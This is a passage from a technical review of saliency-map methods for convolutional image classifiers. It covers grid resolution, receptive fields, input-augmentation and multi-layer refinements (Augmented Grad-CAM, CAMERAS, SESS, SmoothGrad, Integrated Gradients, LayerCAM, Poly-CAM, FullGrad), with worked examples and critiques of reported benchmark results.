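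The loss matters most for small targets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured lift, the share of a map's mass that falls on the target divided by the target's share of the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1. On brain scans with small tumours, the median lift was 2.02 for HiResCAM, which does not average the gradient, and 1.65 for Grad-CAM, which does. The gap was smaller on photographs whose objects filled 44% of the image on average, with a lift of 1.63 for HiResCAM and 1.53 for Grad-CAM. Where global average pooling directly follows the explained layer, each channel's gradient is already the same at every position, so averaging removes nothing.

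In practice, averaging has much the same effect as a blur. Draelos and Carin found that, on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. Kim and colleagues could imitate Grad-CAM's results fairly closely by applying a Gaussian blur to an unaveraged map, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, slightly more than the width of one cell in their 14 by 14 grid. They object that averaging leaves the amount of smoothing to chance, whereas people who apply a blur explicitly can choose the amount.

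### The pixels behind one cell

So far the argument has treated a cell as if it stood for its own block of pixels. In fact a cell depends on a much larger area, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width when the layers form a single chain:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_{l−1}

Here k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and the s are the strides of the layers before it. Each layer widens the field by its window width minus one, multiplied by the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells of its input. In the 16-layer version of VGG, the five blocks of convolutions and pooling add 5, 10, 28, 56 and 112 pixels to the initial 1, for a total of 212. The last block contributes more than half. A cell of the final grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels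 wide, but pixels in an area about 44 times as large can change its value.

The mismatch is greater in newer networks. All the networks that Araujo and colleagues list have a total stride of 32, but the receptive field grows from 212 pixels in VGG-16 to 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101. A field of 483 pixels is more than twice the width of the image, so every cell of the last grid in a ResNet-50 can depend on every pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that, as a result, the pixel responsible for the prediction can in the worst case lie outside the highlighted block.

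Usually the influence is concentrated near the middle. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. A pixel at the centre of the field can reach the cell through many combinations of filter positions, a pixel at the edge through very few. Take a one-dimensional network with three layers, each with filters of width 3 whose weights are all 1. The field is 7 pixels wide, and the numbers of paths from its pixels are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With more layers, these numbers approach a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of

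σ = √( n(k² − 1)/12 )

for n layers of filter width k and stride 1. The width of the full field grows in proportion to n, but σ grows only with √n, so the influential part becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the field. The derivation assumes that all layers use the same weights and leaves out nonlinear steps. Luo and colleagues found nearly Gaussian shapes in networks with random weights and ReLUs as well.

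Even this smaller region is large compared with a cell. Kim and colleagues averaged the gradients of VGG-16's last feature maps over many images and fitted a Gaussian to the result. Its standard deviations were 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. They used the 14 by 14 grid before the last pooling step, where each cell is 16 pixels wide. According to the fitted curve, only about 4% of the influence on a cell comes from its own 16 by 16 pixel block of the image. The block's borders therefore don't mark the edges of the region that influences the cell. Draelos and Carin call upsampling acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships, but this holds only for the region's centre.

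Kim and colleagues therefore replaced bilinear upsampling with a method that spreads each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian of the measured width. They combined this with unaveraged gradients and tested the resulting maps by keeping visible only the half of each photograph where the map was brightest. The network's confidence in the class fell by 39.9%, compared with 47.9% for Grad-CAM. The new maps have no crosses or rhombuses, but they are more spread out. They represent more accurately how imprecisely a cell indicates a location in the image, but do not improve that precision.

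### Full resolution with noise

The gradient with respect to the pixels has the opposite fault. It has a value for every pixel, but Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, describe its maps as many scattered, peaky spots. Draelos and Carin say this "white noise" look keeps the maps from being class-specific in practice.

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the speckle to max-pooling, and they name striding as another source. When a filter of width 3 moves in steps of 2 along one dimension, every second cell lies under two filter positions and the others lie under one. In two dimensions, the count varies between one and four. In the backward pass, a cell under four positions receives four contributions to its gradient while a neighbour may receive only one, which leaves a regular pattern unrelated to the image.

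Muzellec and colleagues removed fine detail from the maps with a filter that keeps only slow variation across the image. They tuned its cut-off for each network and method to maximise a faithfulness score, which is high if the class's probability rises quickly when the image pixels ranked highest by the map are restored and falls quickly when they are removed. On a ResNet-50, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 on images not used for tuning. Grad-CAM, with its coarse grid, scored 0.31. The filtered maps were also more stable against noise added to the image. A third measure, the correlation between a map's values and the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed.

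For one gradient method, the best cut-off on this network was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. The variation that remains after this filtering would fit on a grid of roughly 10 to 20 cells a side. By this measure, most of the apparent resolution of a pixel-gradient map is useless, and the useful part is not much finer than the grids of a network's deeper layers.

### Counting the cells an object covers

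Whether a grid is too coarse depends on the size of the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a simple rule: multiply the fraction of the image that the object covers, ρ, by the number of cells in the grid, N:

n = ρ · N

They expect trouble when n is below about four. The calculation needs only a typical object size and the grid dimensions. For instance, an object that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is the size of a square about 32 pixels wide. It covers 0.02 × 49 = 0.98 cells on a 7 by 7 grid and 0.02 × 784 = 15.7 cells on a 28 by 28 grid.

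| Grid | Cell width | Cells covered by a 2% object | Size of an object that covers four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 0.98 | 8.2% of the image |
| 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 15.7 | 0.51% |
| 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 62.7 | 0.13% |

The number four comes from an argument about the map's brightest point. After bilinear upsampling, that point always lies at the centre of a cell, so it can fall inside the object only if the object contains a cell centre. Suppose the 2% object is a square centred on the corner where four cells meet. It extends just under 16 pixels from that corner horizontally and vertically, but the nearest cell centres are 16 pixels away in both directions, so no choice of weights can put the brightest point inside the object. On the 28 by 28 grid, the same square contains at least nine cell centres wherever it lies.

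Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues require an object to span two cells in each direction, or four in total, so that it contains a cell's centre wherever it lies. One cell in each direction would already guarantee this. They also point out that each cell of the deepest grid combines a 2 by 2 block of the grid before it. The four-cell requirement is best understood as a safety margin, and some margin makes sense because a cell's receptive field extends far beyond its block.

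They call the argument geometric and not a theorem, because real objects are not rectangles lined up with the grid. A strip six cells long and two thirds of a cell high has the area of four cells, yet it can lie between two rows of cell centres and contain none. Even if an object contains a centre, a hit is only possible, because the map must also be brightest at that cell. That depends on the weights and on what the network used.

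### The test on brain tumours

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on 859 brain scans with hand-drawn tumour outlines. Their classifier identified the type of tumour with an accuracy of 97.9%, and its deepest grid had 8 by 8 cells. For each method they counted how often the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour:

| Tumour | Share of image | Cells covered | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
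|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 53.1% | 55.7% | 57.7% |

Pituitary tumours, which cover less than one cell on average, were the hardest for all four methods. The rule predicted that these tumours would be difficult, but the grid alone cannot explain results this poor, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the rule predicted the failure. A round tumour of 0.90 cells, placed at random, would contain a cell centre about 86% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the tumours vary in size, but hardly as low as 1%. A point chosen at random would fall inside the tumour about 1.4% of the time, so Grad-CAM did no better than chance and Grad-CAM++ did worse. LayerCAM reached 12.3% on the same grid, so the weights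 still made a difference.

The position of these tumours may have contributed. The pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, and the midline of an 8 by 8 grid is a border between cells. The nearest cell centres are 15 pixels from that border. If a scan from the front or from above is well centred, a round tumour of average size would extend about 16 pixels to either side of the border, just far enough to reach those centres. It would contain a centre only if its middle also lay within about 6 pixels of a row of centres, which would happen about 39% of the time instead of 86%. Repeating the test with the images shifted by half a cell would show how much this matters.

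Gliomas and meningiomas, the other two types of tumour, cover a similar number of cells, but Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the meningiomas five times as often. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognize gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, outside the outline. A map that correctly highlighted those changes would miss the tumour. They therefore treat the number of cells as an upper limit on precision, not as a prediction of it.

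In tests on photographs with a 7 by 7 grid, adding a finer layer to the map increased the share of its mass on the object when objects were small and reduced it when they were large. The change came where objects covered between 3.3 and 4.5 cells on average, which fits the predicted threshold of four well. But the geometric argument is about the map's brightest point, and for that the finer layer helped at every object size, though by less as objects grew. Four cells is therefore a reasonable working figure for deciding when to look for a finer grid, but the measurements do not confirm the reasoning behind it.

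## Sharpening a map by transforming the input

Combining the maps from several altered copies of an image can give a finer map from the same layer. Shifting, enlarging or cropping the image places the cells of the last grid over different parts of the object, so each copy gives a coarse map with different values. Together, these maps can recover detail that each of them lacks. Averaging pixel gradients over many altered copies also reduces their speckle.

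### What a half-cell shift adds

Suppose a one-dimensional fine map has the values 0, 2, 6, 0, 0, 0, and each cell of the coarse map holds the average of two adjacent values. The coarse map is then 1, 3, 0. Other fine maps, such as 2, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, give the same coarse map. Running the network again on the same image also returns 1, 3, 0, so it does not help to choose between the fine maps.

Now shift the image to the right by one place, which is half a cell, and let a zero enter at the left edge. The cells then average different pairs of places:

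| Fine map | Coarse map | Coarse map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 3 |

The two coarse maps together determine the fine map, one place at a time. The first shifted cell is 0 and averages the zero from the edge with the first place, so the first place is 0. The first unshifted cell is 1 and averages the first two places, so the second place is 2·1 − 0 = 2. The second shifted cell is 4 and averages the second and third places, so the third place is 2·4 − 2 = 6. The remaining places follow in the same way. A shift by a whole cell would only have moved the unshifted map's values along, to 0, 1, 3.

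Averaging the two coarse maps gives a blurred version of the fine map, with the peak in the right place. Assigning each cell's value to both of its places, moving the shifted map back and taking the mean gives 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0, 0. Solving the equations recovers the fine map exactly but is sensitive to errors in the coarse maps. If the shifted map had 4.5 instead of 4 in its second cell, the solution would be 0, 2, 7, −1, 1, −1, which is off by 1 in every place from the third onwards.

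### Solving for the fine map

Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, do the same in two dimensions with shifted and rotated copies. They assume that the Grad-CAM map g_l of copy l is a shrunken version of one unknown fine map h:

g_l ≈ D A_l h

Here A_l is the shift and rotation that produced the copy, and D shrinks the result to the coarse grid. They then search for the h that minimises

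½ Σ_l ‖D A_l h − g_l‖² + λ·TV(h) + (μ/2)·‖h‖²

The first term measures how badly h reproduces the coarse maps. TV, the total variation, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring places. In the one-dimensional example it is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 for the true map and 19 for the zigzag from the wrong reading, so this term penalizes zigzags more heavily but still allows a few sharp edges. The last term keeps the values small and makes the search more stable.

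Morbidelli and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on the validation images of the 2015 ImageNet localisation challenge. They made 99 copies of each image, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels, and chose λ and μ by hand on five images. To locate the object, they drew a box around the largest connected area above 15% of the map's maximum. The localisation error was 59.1% with a single Grad-CAM map and 57.3% with the reconstructed one. Taking the maximum of the aligned maps at each pixel gave 58.2%, which is half of the improvement and requires no optimisation. Averaging them gave 59.6%, worse than a single map, probably because averaging blurs the map and makes the box too large at such a low threshold. A gain of 1.8 points is small for 100 forward and backward passes plus the optimisation.

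The method may be more useful for pictures that do not look unusual when rotated. Morbidelli and colleagues also applied it to plots of the defects on silicon wafers, which they could rotate by any angle. The network's grid had only 12 by 12 cells. On a wafer with two scratches, Grad-CAM did not bring out both, but the reconstructed map did. The researchers show a few examples like this but give no error rates.

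The assumption of a single fine map is the weak point. Morbidelli and colleagues expect the copies to be informative because networks respond somewhat differently to shifted and rotated images. The useful part of this difference comes from the new position of the grid, as in the example above. The rest arises because the network computes something else on the altered image, and the optimisation cannot separate the two parts.

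Augmented Score-CAM applies the idea to Score-CAM, which gets its weights from masked images. In *Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Visual Explanations in Images*, Ibrahim makes a Score-CAM map for each altered copy and merges the maps into one. The main obstacle is computing time. At the speed Cai measured for Score-CAM on a ResNet-50, 100 copies would take nearly four minutes per image.

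### Enlarging the whole image

Enlarging the image from 224 to 672 pixels increases the last grid from 7 by 7 to 21 by 21 cells, so an object that fills 2% of the image covers almost nine cells instead of one. The enlargement adds no information, but each cell now depends on a smaller part of the image. The receptive field of a ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than a 224-pixel image but less than half as wide as a 1,000-pixel image.

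Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, combine seven sizes, the largest about 1,000 pixels wide. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the class that the network predicts for the original image.
2. Enlarge the image to the next size by bilinear interpolation and run the network. If the predicted class has changed, skip this copy.
3. Otherwise, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the gradients of the class score, resize both to the size of the original image and add them to two running totals.
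4. After the last size, divide both totals by the number of copies kept.
5. Multiply the averaged gradients by the averaged feature maps at each pixel, sum over the feature maps, apply a ReLU and rescale.

In symbols, with bars for the averages over the copies,

L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k ḡ_k(p) Ā_k(p) )

This resembles HiResCAM, but averaging before multiplying can give a different result from multiplying first. Suppose that at some pixel one copy has gradient 2 and activation 0, and the other has gradient 0 and activation 2. Gradient times activation is zero in both copies, but the average gradient and average activation are both 1, so the combined map has the value 1 there.

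When a network ends with global average pooling and the feature maps are taken from just before it, the gradient is the same in every cell. The method then has no gradient detail to preserve, although Jalwana and colleagues see preserving it as a main strength. The formula reduces to the average of the enlarged CAM maps, followed by a ReLU, so for ResNet-50 the gain comes entirely from the larger images.

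They also argue that larger inputs must make the map more accurate, because interpolating from a finer grid leaves smaller errors. This assumes that the different grids are samples of the same underlying map. But for a network trained at 224 pixels, objects in an image 1,000 pixels wide are more than four times their usual width, and that alone can change the feature maps.

Computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels, so using seven passes instead of 100 saves less computation than the number of passes suggests. If the seven sizes are evenly spaced, they take about 60 times as much computation as a single pass at 224 pixels.

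### Cutting patches at several scales

*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) also enlarges the image, but then cuts it into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, so that the network always works at the input size it was trained on. It uses up to 12 versions of the image, with the shorter side growing from 224 to 928 pixels in steps of 64. The patches overlap only where necessary to cover the borders.

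The method runs each patch through the network to get its score for the chosen class. It discards the patches with the lowest scores and makes a saliency map for each of the others with Grad-CAM or any other saliency method. It rescales these maps to run from 0 to 1, returns them to their patches' positions in the image, multiplies each by its patch's score and averages them. In one example, keeping only the top 1% of patches reduced 303 patches to four, all on the object.

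The averaging can make a pixel that only one patch's map highlights much brighter than a pixel that every map highlights. It leaves out zeros at each pixel, because a zero usually means that a patch did not cover the pixel, but a patch that does cover the pixel can also have a value of zero there. If four patches cover a pixel and their weighted values are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the result is 0.8, whereas 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.275.

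CAMERAS and SESS used the same test, the pointing game, which counts how often the map's brightest point falls inside the annotated object. The images came from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs with annotated objects. The figures are percentages, averaged over classes:

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
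| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |
| Grad-CAM with SESS | 90.4 | 93.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

On ResNet-50, SESS and CAMERAS both clearly improve on Grad-CAM, CAMERAS slightly more. On VGG-16 only SESS makes much difference, and CAMERAS is slightly worse than Grad-CAM on one of the two datasets. Tursun and colleagues observed on an example image that ResNet-50 was more robust than VGG-16 to changes of scale. This would explain why VGG-16 gains so little from enlarged images and more from patches of the usual size. The gains are larger on difficult images, those with small objects and distractors. On the difficult images in COCO, SESS raises Grad-CAM's score with ResNet-50 from 52.3% to 63.2%.

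These results measure localisation. Picking the patches with the highest class score is a simple way to search for an object, and it would work even if the network had relied on the background to classify the whole photograph. A crop removes much of that background, so its map may explain a different decision from the one the network made on the whole photograph. Tursun and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, which measure how the class score changes when the highlighted pixels are restored or removed. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the combined score rose only from 56.0 to 57.3.

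Filtering keeps the running time of SESS reasonable. On the hardware used in the experiments, Grad-CAM alone took 0.03 seconds per image. Adding SESS at 12 scales raised this to 3.96 seconds without filtering, and to 0.70 seconds with only the top 1% of patches kept.

Jalwana and colleagues also support CAMERAS with evidence from attacks on the network. They computed small changes to an image that make a ResNet-50 give a wrong answer, and penalised changes outside the region CAMERAS highlighted. The size of the changes fell by 56.5% on average, while the network remained 99.99% confident in the wrong answer, so changes concentrated in the highlighted region are enough to mislead it. But penalising changes in most of the image would tend to shrink them whatever map was used, so showing that the map's fine detail helps would require a comparison with a coarse or random map.

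### Training an upsampler

A trained upsampler learns to fill in the detail, so it can avoid running the network on many copies of every new image. FeatUp, the upsampler for feature maps described earlier, uses the principle behind Augmented Grad-CAM in its training. Its enlarged feature maps, when shrunk again, must match the coarse feature maps that the network produces for slightly shifted, flipped or zoomed copies of the image. FeatUp enlarges the feature maps before the weighted sum, so the same enlarged maps can be used for every class.

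*F-CAM* (2021) enlarges the CAM map itself with trained layers. It tests this on CUB, a dataset of bird species, and on OpenImages, with VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 as classifiers. In the bird experiments, models were selected by how well a box drawn around the map matched the annotated box, which makes sense if the aim is to locate birds. The sharper outline is weaker evidence of what the classifier used, because the added layers can learn where objects usually end even if the classifier doesn't use their edges.

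All high-resolution methods share this difficulty. In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues class Augmented Grad-CAM, Augmented Score-CAM and F-CAM as high-resolution methods and warn that high resolution can amplify noise if the map is not specific enough to the class.

### Averaging over added noise

Pixel gradients already have full resolution, so here the copies serve to remove speckle. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the mean:

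L(x) = (1/n) Σ_i g(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They named the method SmoothGrad.

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) from the first section, whose derivative swings between −9 and 11, shows how this works. Averaged over Gaussian noise, the derivative becomes

1 + 10 cos(1000x) · exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.003, the exponential is about 0.011, so the average over infinitely many samples stays between 0.89 and 1.11. With 50 samples, the random error in this deliberately rough example is still about 1, as large as the slope, and it falls only as 1/√n.

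SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is the same as taking the gradient of the average score over those copies. It therefore explains a smoothed version of the network, which can behave differently from the network itself if the noise is strong. Noise of this kind can also be used to certify a map's stability.

The choice of σ is a compromise. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values (25 to 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255) usually worked well on an Inception-v3 network, though the best level depended on the image. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples, so a typical map takes 50 forward and backward passes. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and combining this with averaging over noisy samples improved them further.

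The SmoothGrad paper judged these results by eye. Across 200 random images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient, especially when the background was uniform. This supports the claim that the maps are easier to read, but a smoother map can still misrepresent what the network used. The paper acknowledges that the improvement may have causes other than the removal of meaningless fluctuations. For example, noise may affect some textures differently from others.

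Added noise can also push a pixel outside the range of valid values. With a range from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, a black pixel falls below zero half of the time, whereas a mid-grey one leaves the range in only about 1% of samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid samples and puts it at 12.6%. But it defines this noise as the probability of drawing a value outside the range, so the figure does not measure how much speckle those samples cause.

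NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups them with SmoothGrad. Pham lists smoothed versions of CAM methods, including Smooth Grad-CAM++ and *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020), which adds smoothing to Score-CAM. For Grad-CAM on a network with global average pooling, averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image would not change the map, because the gradient of the raw score at the last grid is the same for every image. Only averaging the feature maps could make a difference.

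### Averaging along a path

Averaging over nearby images does not help against saturation if the score is flat for all of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average over a whole path of images, from a reference image x′ to the actual image x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives pixel value i the amount

L_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

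With a black reference image, the path consists of the same photograph at every brightness from 0 to 100%.

In the earlier saturation example, y = 1 − max(1 − x, 0) at x = 2, the gradient along the path from x′ = 0 is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives 1, the full rise in the score from 0 to 1. In general, the values add up to the image's score minus the reference's, so the method has the completeness that the plain gradient lacks.

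Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images on the path, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 images are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise users to check the total and increase m if it is off.

The reference stands for the absence of evidence, so its class score should be close to zero. But a low score is not enough. If the reference were a picture of a microscope, changed imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" was zero, the map would mix features of the microscope with those of the actual image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image or one of pure noise, and observe that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

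But a map with a black reference can never highlight black pixels, whatever their effect on the score, because x_i − x′_i = 0 for any pixel that equals the reference. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, where a black reference leaves the ball dark. A white reference would highlight the ball but could never highlight the background. Neither map is simply wrong, since each compares the photograph with a different starting point. Anyone who shows such a map should therefore name the reference.

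The attribution also depends on the path from the reference to the image. Suppose the score is the smaller of two input values, which are 1 and 3 in the image and both 0 in the reference. The first value is always the smaller along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the full score of 1. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but they call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

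They supported the method mainly with these mathematical properties and with example images. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the map of one retinal scan was concentrated on a few lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. They did not rank methods by an empirical score, because none of the tests they considered could separate faults in the map from faults in the network or in the altered images.

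### When the copies disagree

All these methods rely on the network treating the altered copies much like the original. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, measured how well this holds for pixel-level maps. They rotated, scaled and shifted ImageNet photographs, and compared the map of each altered image with the original map altered in the same way. They divided the stability of the map by the stability of the class probability, so a ratio of 1 means the map is as stable as the prediction.

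On 391 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, the plain gradient scored only 0.13 for rotation, 0.12 for scaling and 0.25 for shifts. Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher, with 0.21, 0.23 and 0.33. Training the network on more heavily altered images made little difference. Some of this instability is to be expected because max-pooling and strides leave a pattern in the gradient that depends on how the image lies on the grid. The study did not include CAM methods, whose coarse maps probably change less.

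A stable map is not necessarily a better one. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the same three changes. But when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it ranked highest, the class probability fell less than with most other methods. They attribute this to the method partly reconstructing the image and depending little on the network, as earlier work had shown.

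Transforming the input sometimes changes the classifier's prediction. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows two ordinary photographs enlarged with a trained super-resolution network. The prediction changed from correct to wrong for one and from wrong to correct for the other. CAMERAS would drop copies whose predicted class changed, but it would keep a copy whose probability for that class fell from 0.9 to 0.3 if the class still ranked first. Augmented Grad-CAM's objective gives every copy equal weight.

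The combined map shows none of this. Two aligned maps with values (4, 0) and (0, 4) average to (2, 2), as do two maps that both have values (2, 2). Showing the standard deviation at each pixel next to the average would distinguish the two cases without further passes through the network. Tursun and colleagues also suggest looking at the separate maps before combining them, which is how they compared VGG-16 with ResNet-50.

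## Sharpening a map by changing or combining layers

A finer map can also be made without running the network on many altered copies of the image, because a single forward pass already computes finer grids in the earlier layers. However, maps made from these layers are noisy and less specific to the class. The *Grad-CAM* paper shows maps for "tiger cat" from successive layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older network, and the localisation gets steadily worse towards the input. Noisy gradients are not the only cause, since maps from a single early layer still highlighted areas all over the image when Englebert and colleagues weighted the feature maps using forward passes instead of gradients.

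### A separate weight for every cell

In a shallow layer, a single weight per feature map summarises the gradients poorly. For example, a feature map for vertical edges may be active both on a gazelle's leg and on a fence behind it. If the gradient of the "gazelle" score is 2 at the leg and −2 at the fence, the mean gradient is zero. Grad-CAM then gives the feature map zero weight, so it highlights neither the leg nor the fence. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Winsor-CAM* that gradients in early layers can switch sign like this.

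Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, give every cell its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g_k(p)) · A_k(p) )

The leg now gets 5·2 = 10 and the fence 0. Jiang and colleagues make such maps at several depths and merge them to find precise object positions for tasks such as segmentation when only image labels are available.

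HiResCAM would give the same picture here, but the two methods differ where several feature maps overlap. If 64 feature maps all have the value 1 at some cell and their gradients are +1 or −1 at random, HiResCAM's sum is usually between −16 and 16, but LayerCAM's is about 32. In LayerCAM, noise in the gradients therefore brightens every active cell instead of largely cancelling out, and a map from a shallow layer can show mostly how active each place is.

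Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom-CAM*, keep the negative gradients in the sum, much like HiResCAM, and apply the calculation to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They rescale each layer's map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it and keep the largest value at each place:

L(p) = max over layers l of U(L_l)(p)

where U stands for upsampling. They chose the maximum because averaging blurred the result.

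In a localisation test on ImageNet, with boxes drawn in much the same way as for Augmented Grad-CAM, the error was 59.1%, against 62.0% for Grad-CAM. Both figures include the 31.9% of images that the network misclassified, which count as errors wherever the box is. Among the correctly classified images, the box was right for 60%, against 56% for Grad-CAM. The last layer contributed most to this result. A drawback of taking the maximum is that a single stray peak in any of the 13 maps can reach full brightness in the final one, because rescaling gives every layer's brightest point the value 1.

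### Using deep maps to filter shallow ones

Multiplying the maps avoids this problem, because a bright spot in a shallow map then disappears wherever the deep map is dark. Englebert and colleagues do this step by step in Poly-CAM, starting with an ordinary CAM map at the last layer and working back towards the image. At each step they compute

P_l = Norm(L_l) · U(P_{l+1})

where P_{l+1} is the result so far, L_l is the CAM map of the next finer layer, and Norm divides each cell of L_l by the mean of its surrounding block.

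Suppose the coarse map has the values 4 and 1, and the finer map has two cells for each, with the values 1, 3, 10 and 30. Multiplying the maps directly would give 4, 12, 10 and 30, which puts the maximum under the coarse cell with the lower value. Dividing the finer map by its block means, 2 and 20, normalises it to 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the product is then 2, 6, 0.5 and 1.5. Each pair still averages to its coarse value, though this is only approximately true of the actual method, which interpolates between blocks. The deep layer thus determines each block's total, and the shallow layer affects only how that total is distributed within the block.

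The weights come from masking the image, as in Score-CAM, but in both directions:

α_k = ReLU( P(x) + P(x · H_k) − P(x · (1 − H_k)) )

Here P is the probability of the class and H_k is the same enlarged feature map as in Score-CAM. The weight is large if the highlighted part alone gives a high probability and hiding it gives a low one. The calculation uses five layers of VGG-16 with 1,472 feature maps in total, so one saliency map takes about 2,900 forward passes.

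Englebert and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. The scores below are the result of an insertion test minus that of a deletion test, so higher is better:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Zoom-CAM does as well as Poly-CAM on VGG-16 with a single backward pass. Englebert and colleagues consider Zoom-CAM's maps noisier and regard visual inspection as the final standard. Poly-CAM's maps pick out the spots of a spotted salamander, and for a compass that VGG-16 misclassified as a chainsaw, they isolate the parts that look like a chainsaw. But a map that follows visible edges will look convincing even if the network's prediction did not depend on those edges.

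Englebert and colleagues also tried weights based only on hiding or only on revealing. Hiding gave more weight to the surroundings, such as part of a mountain in the map for "barn". The surroundings may not be enough to identify a barn, but hiding them can still lower the probability of "barn". They conclude that no single map can show both kinds of importance.

RefineCAM (2026), by Domeniconi and colleagues, simplifies the multiplication. It enlarges the maps of a shallow layer l and of all the chosen deeper layers to the size of the image and multiplies them:

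L(p) = Π_{l' ≥ l} U(L_{l'})(p)

The maps can come from any CAM method. If the shallow map has the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 at three places and the deep map has 1, 1 and 0.1, multiplying them place by place gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.08. Domeniconi and colleagues compare this to a logical "and", because a place stays bright only if every layer highlights it. A zero in any layer makes the product zero, so the shallow layers cannot restore a part of the object that the deep map misses.

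### Adding up every layer

Fu and colleagues showed that the score of a ReLU network is the sum of gradient times activation plus a remainder from the constants in later layers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start at the pixels and give the remainder a place in the map as well. For a ReLU network with constants b_j,

y = Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂y/∂b_j

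For example, y = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 is 9.5 at x = 2. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so x contributes 6·2 = 12. The gradient with respect to the constant −1 is 3, so that constant contributes −3. The final constant contributes 0.5. The contributions add up to y, since 12 − 3 + 0.5 = 9.5.

A convolution adds the same constant at every position, but each position has its own gradient, so the contributions form a grid as fine as the feature map. The FullGrad map combines these grids from all layers with the pixel term. In VGG-16, no single layer's grid outlined the object well, but the combination did. The equation above is exact, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists completeness among the method's properties. But *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes a further step that aligns the grids before adding them, and rescaling grids separately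 generally changes their total.

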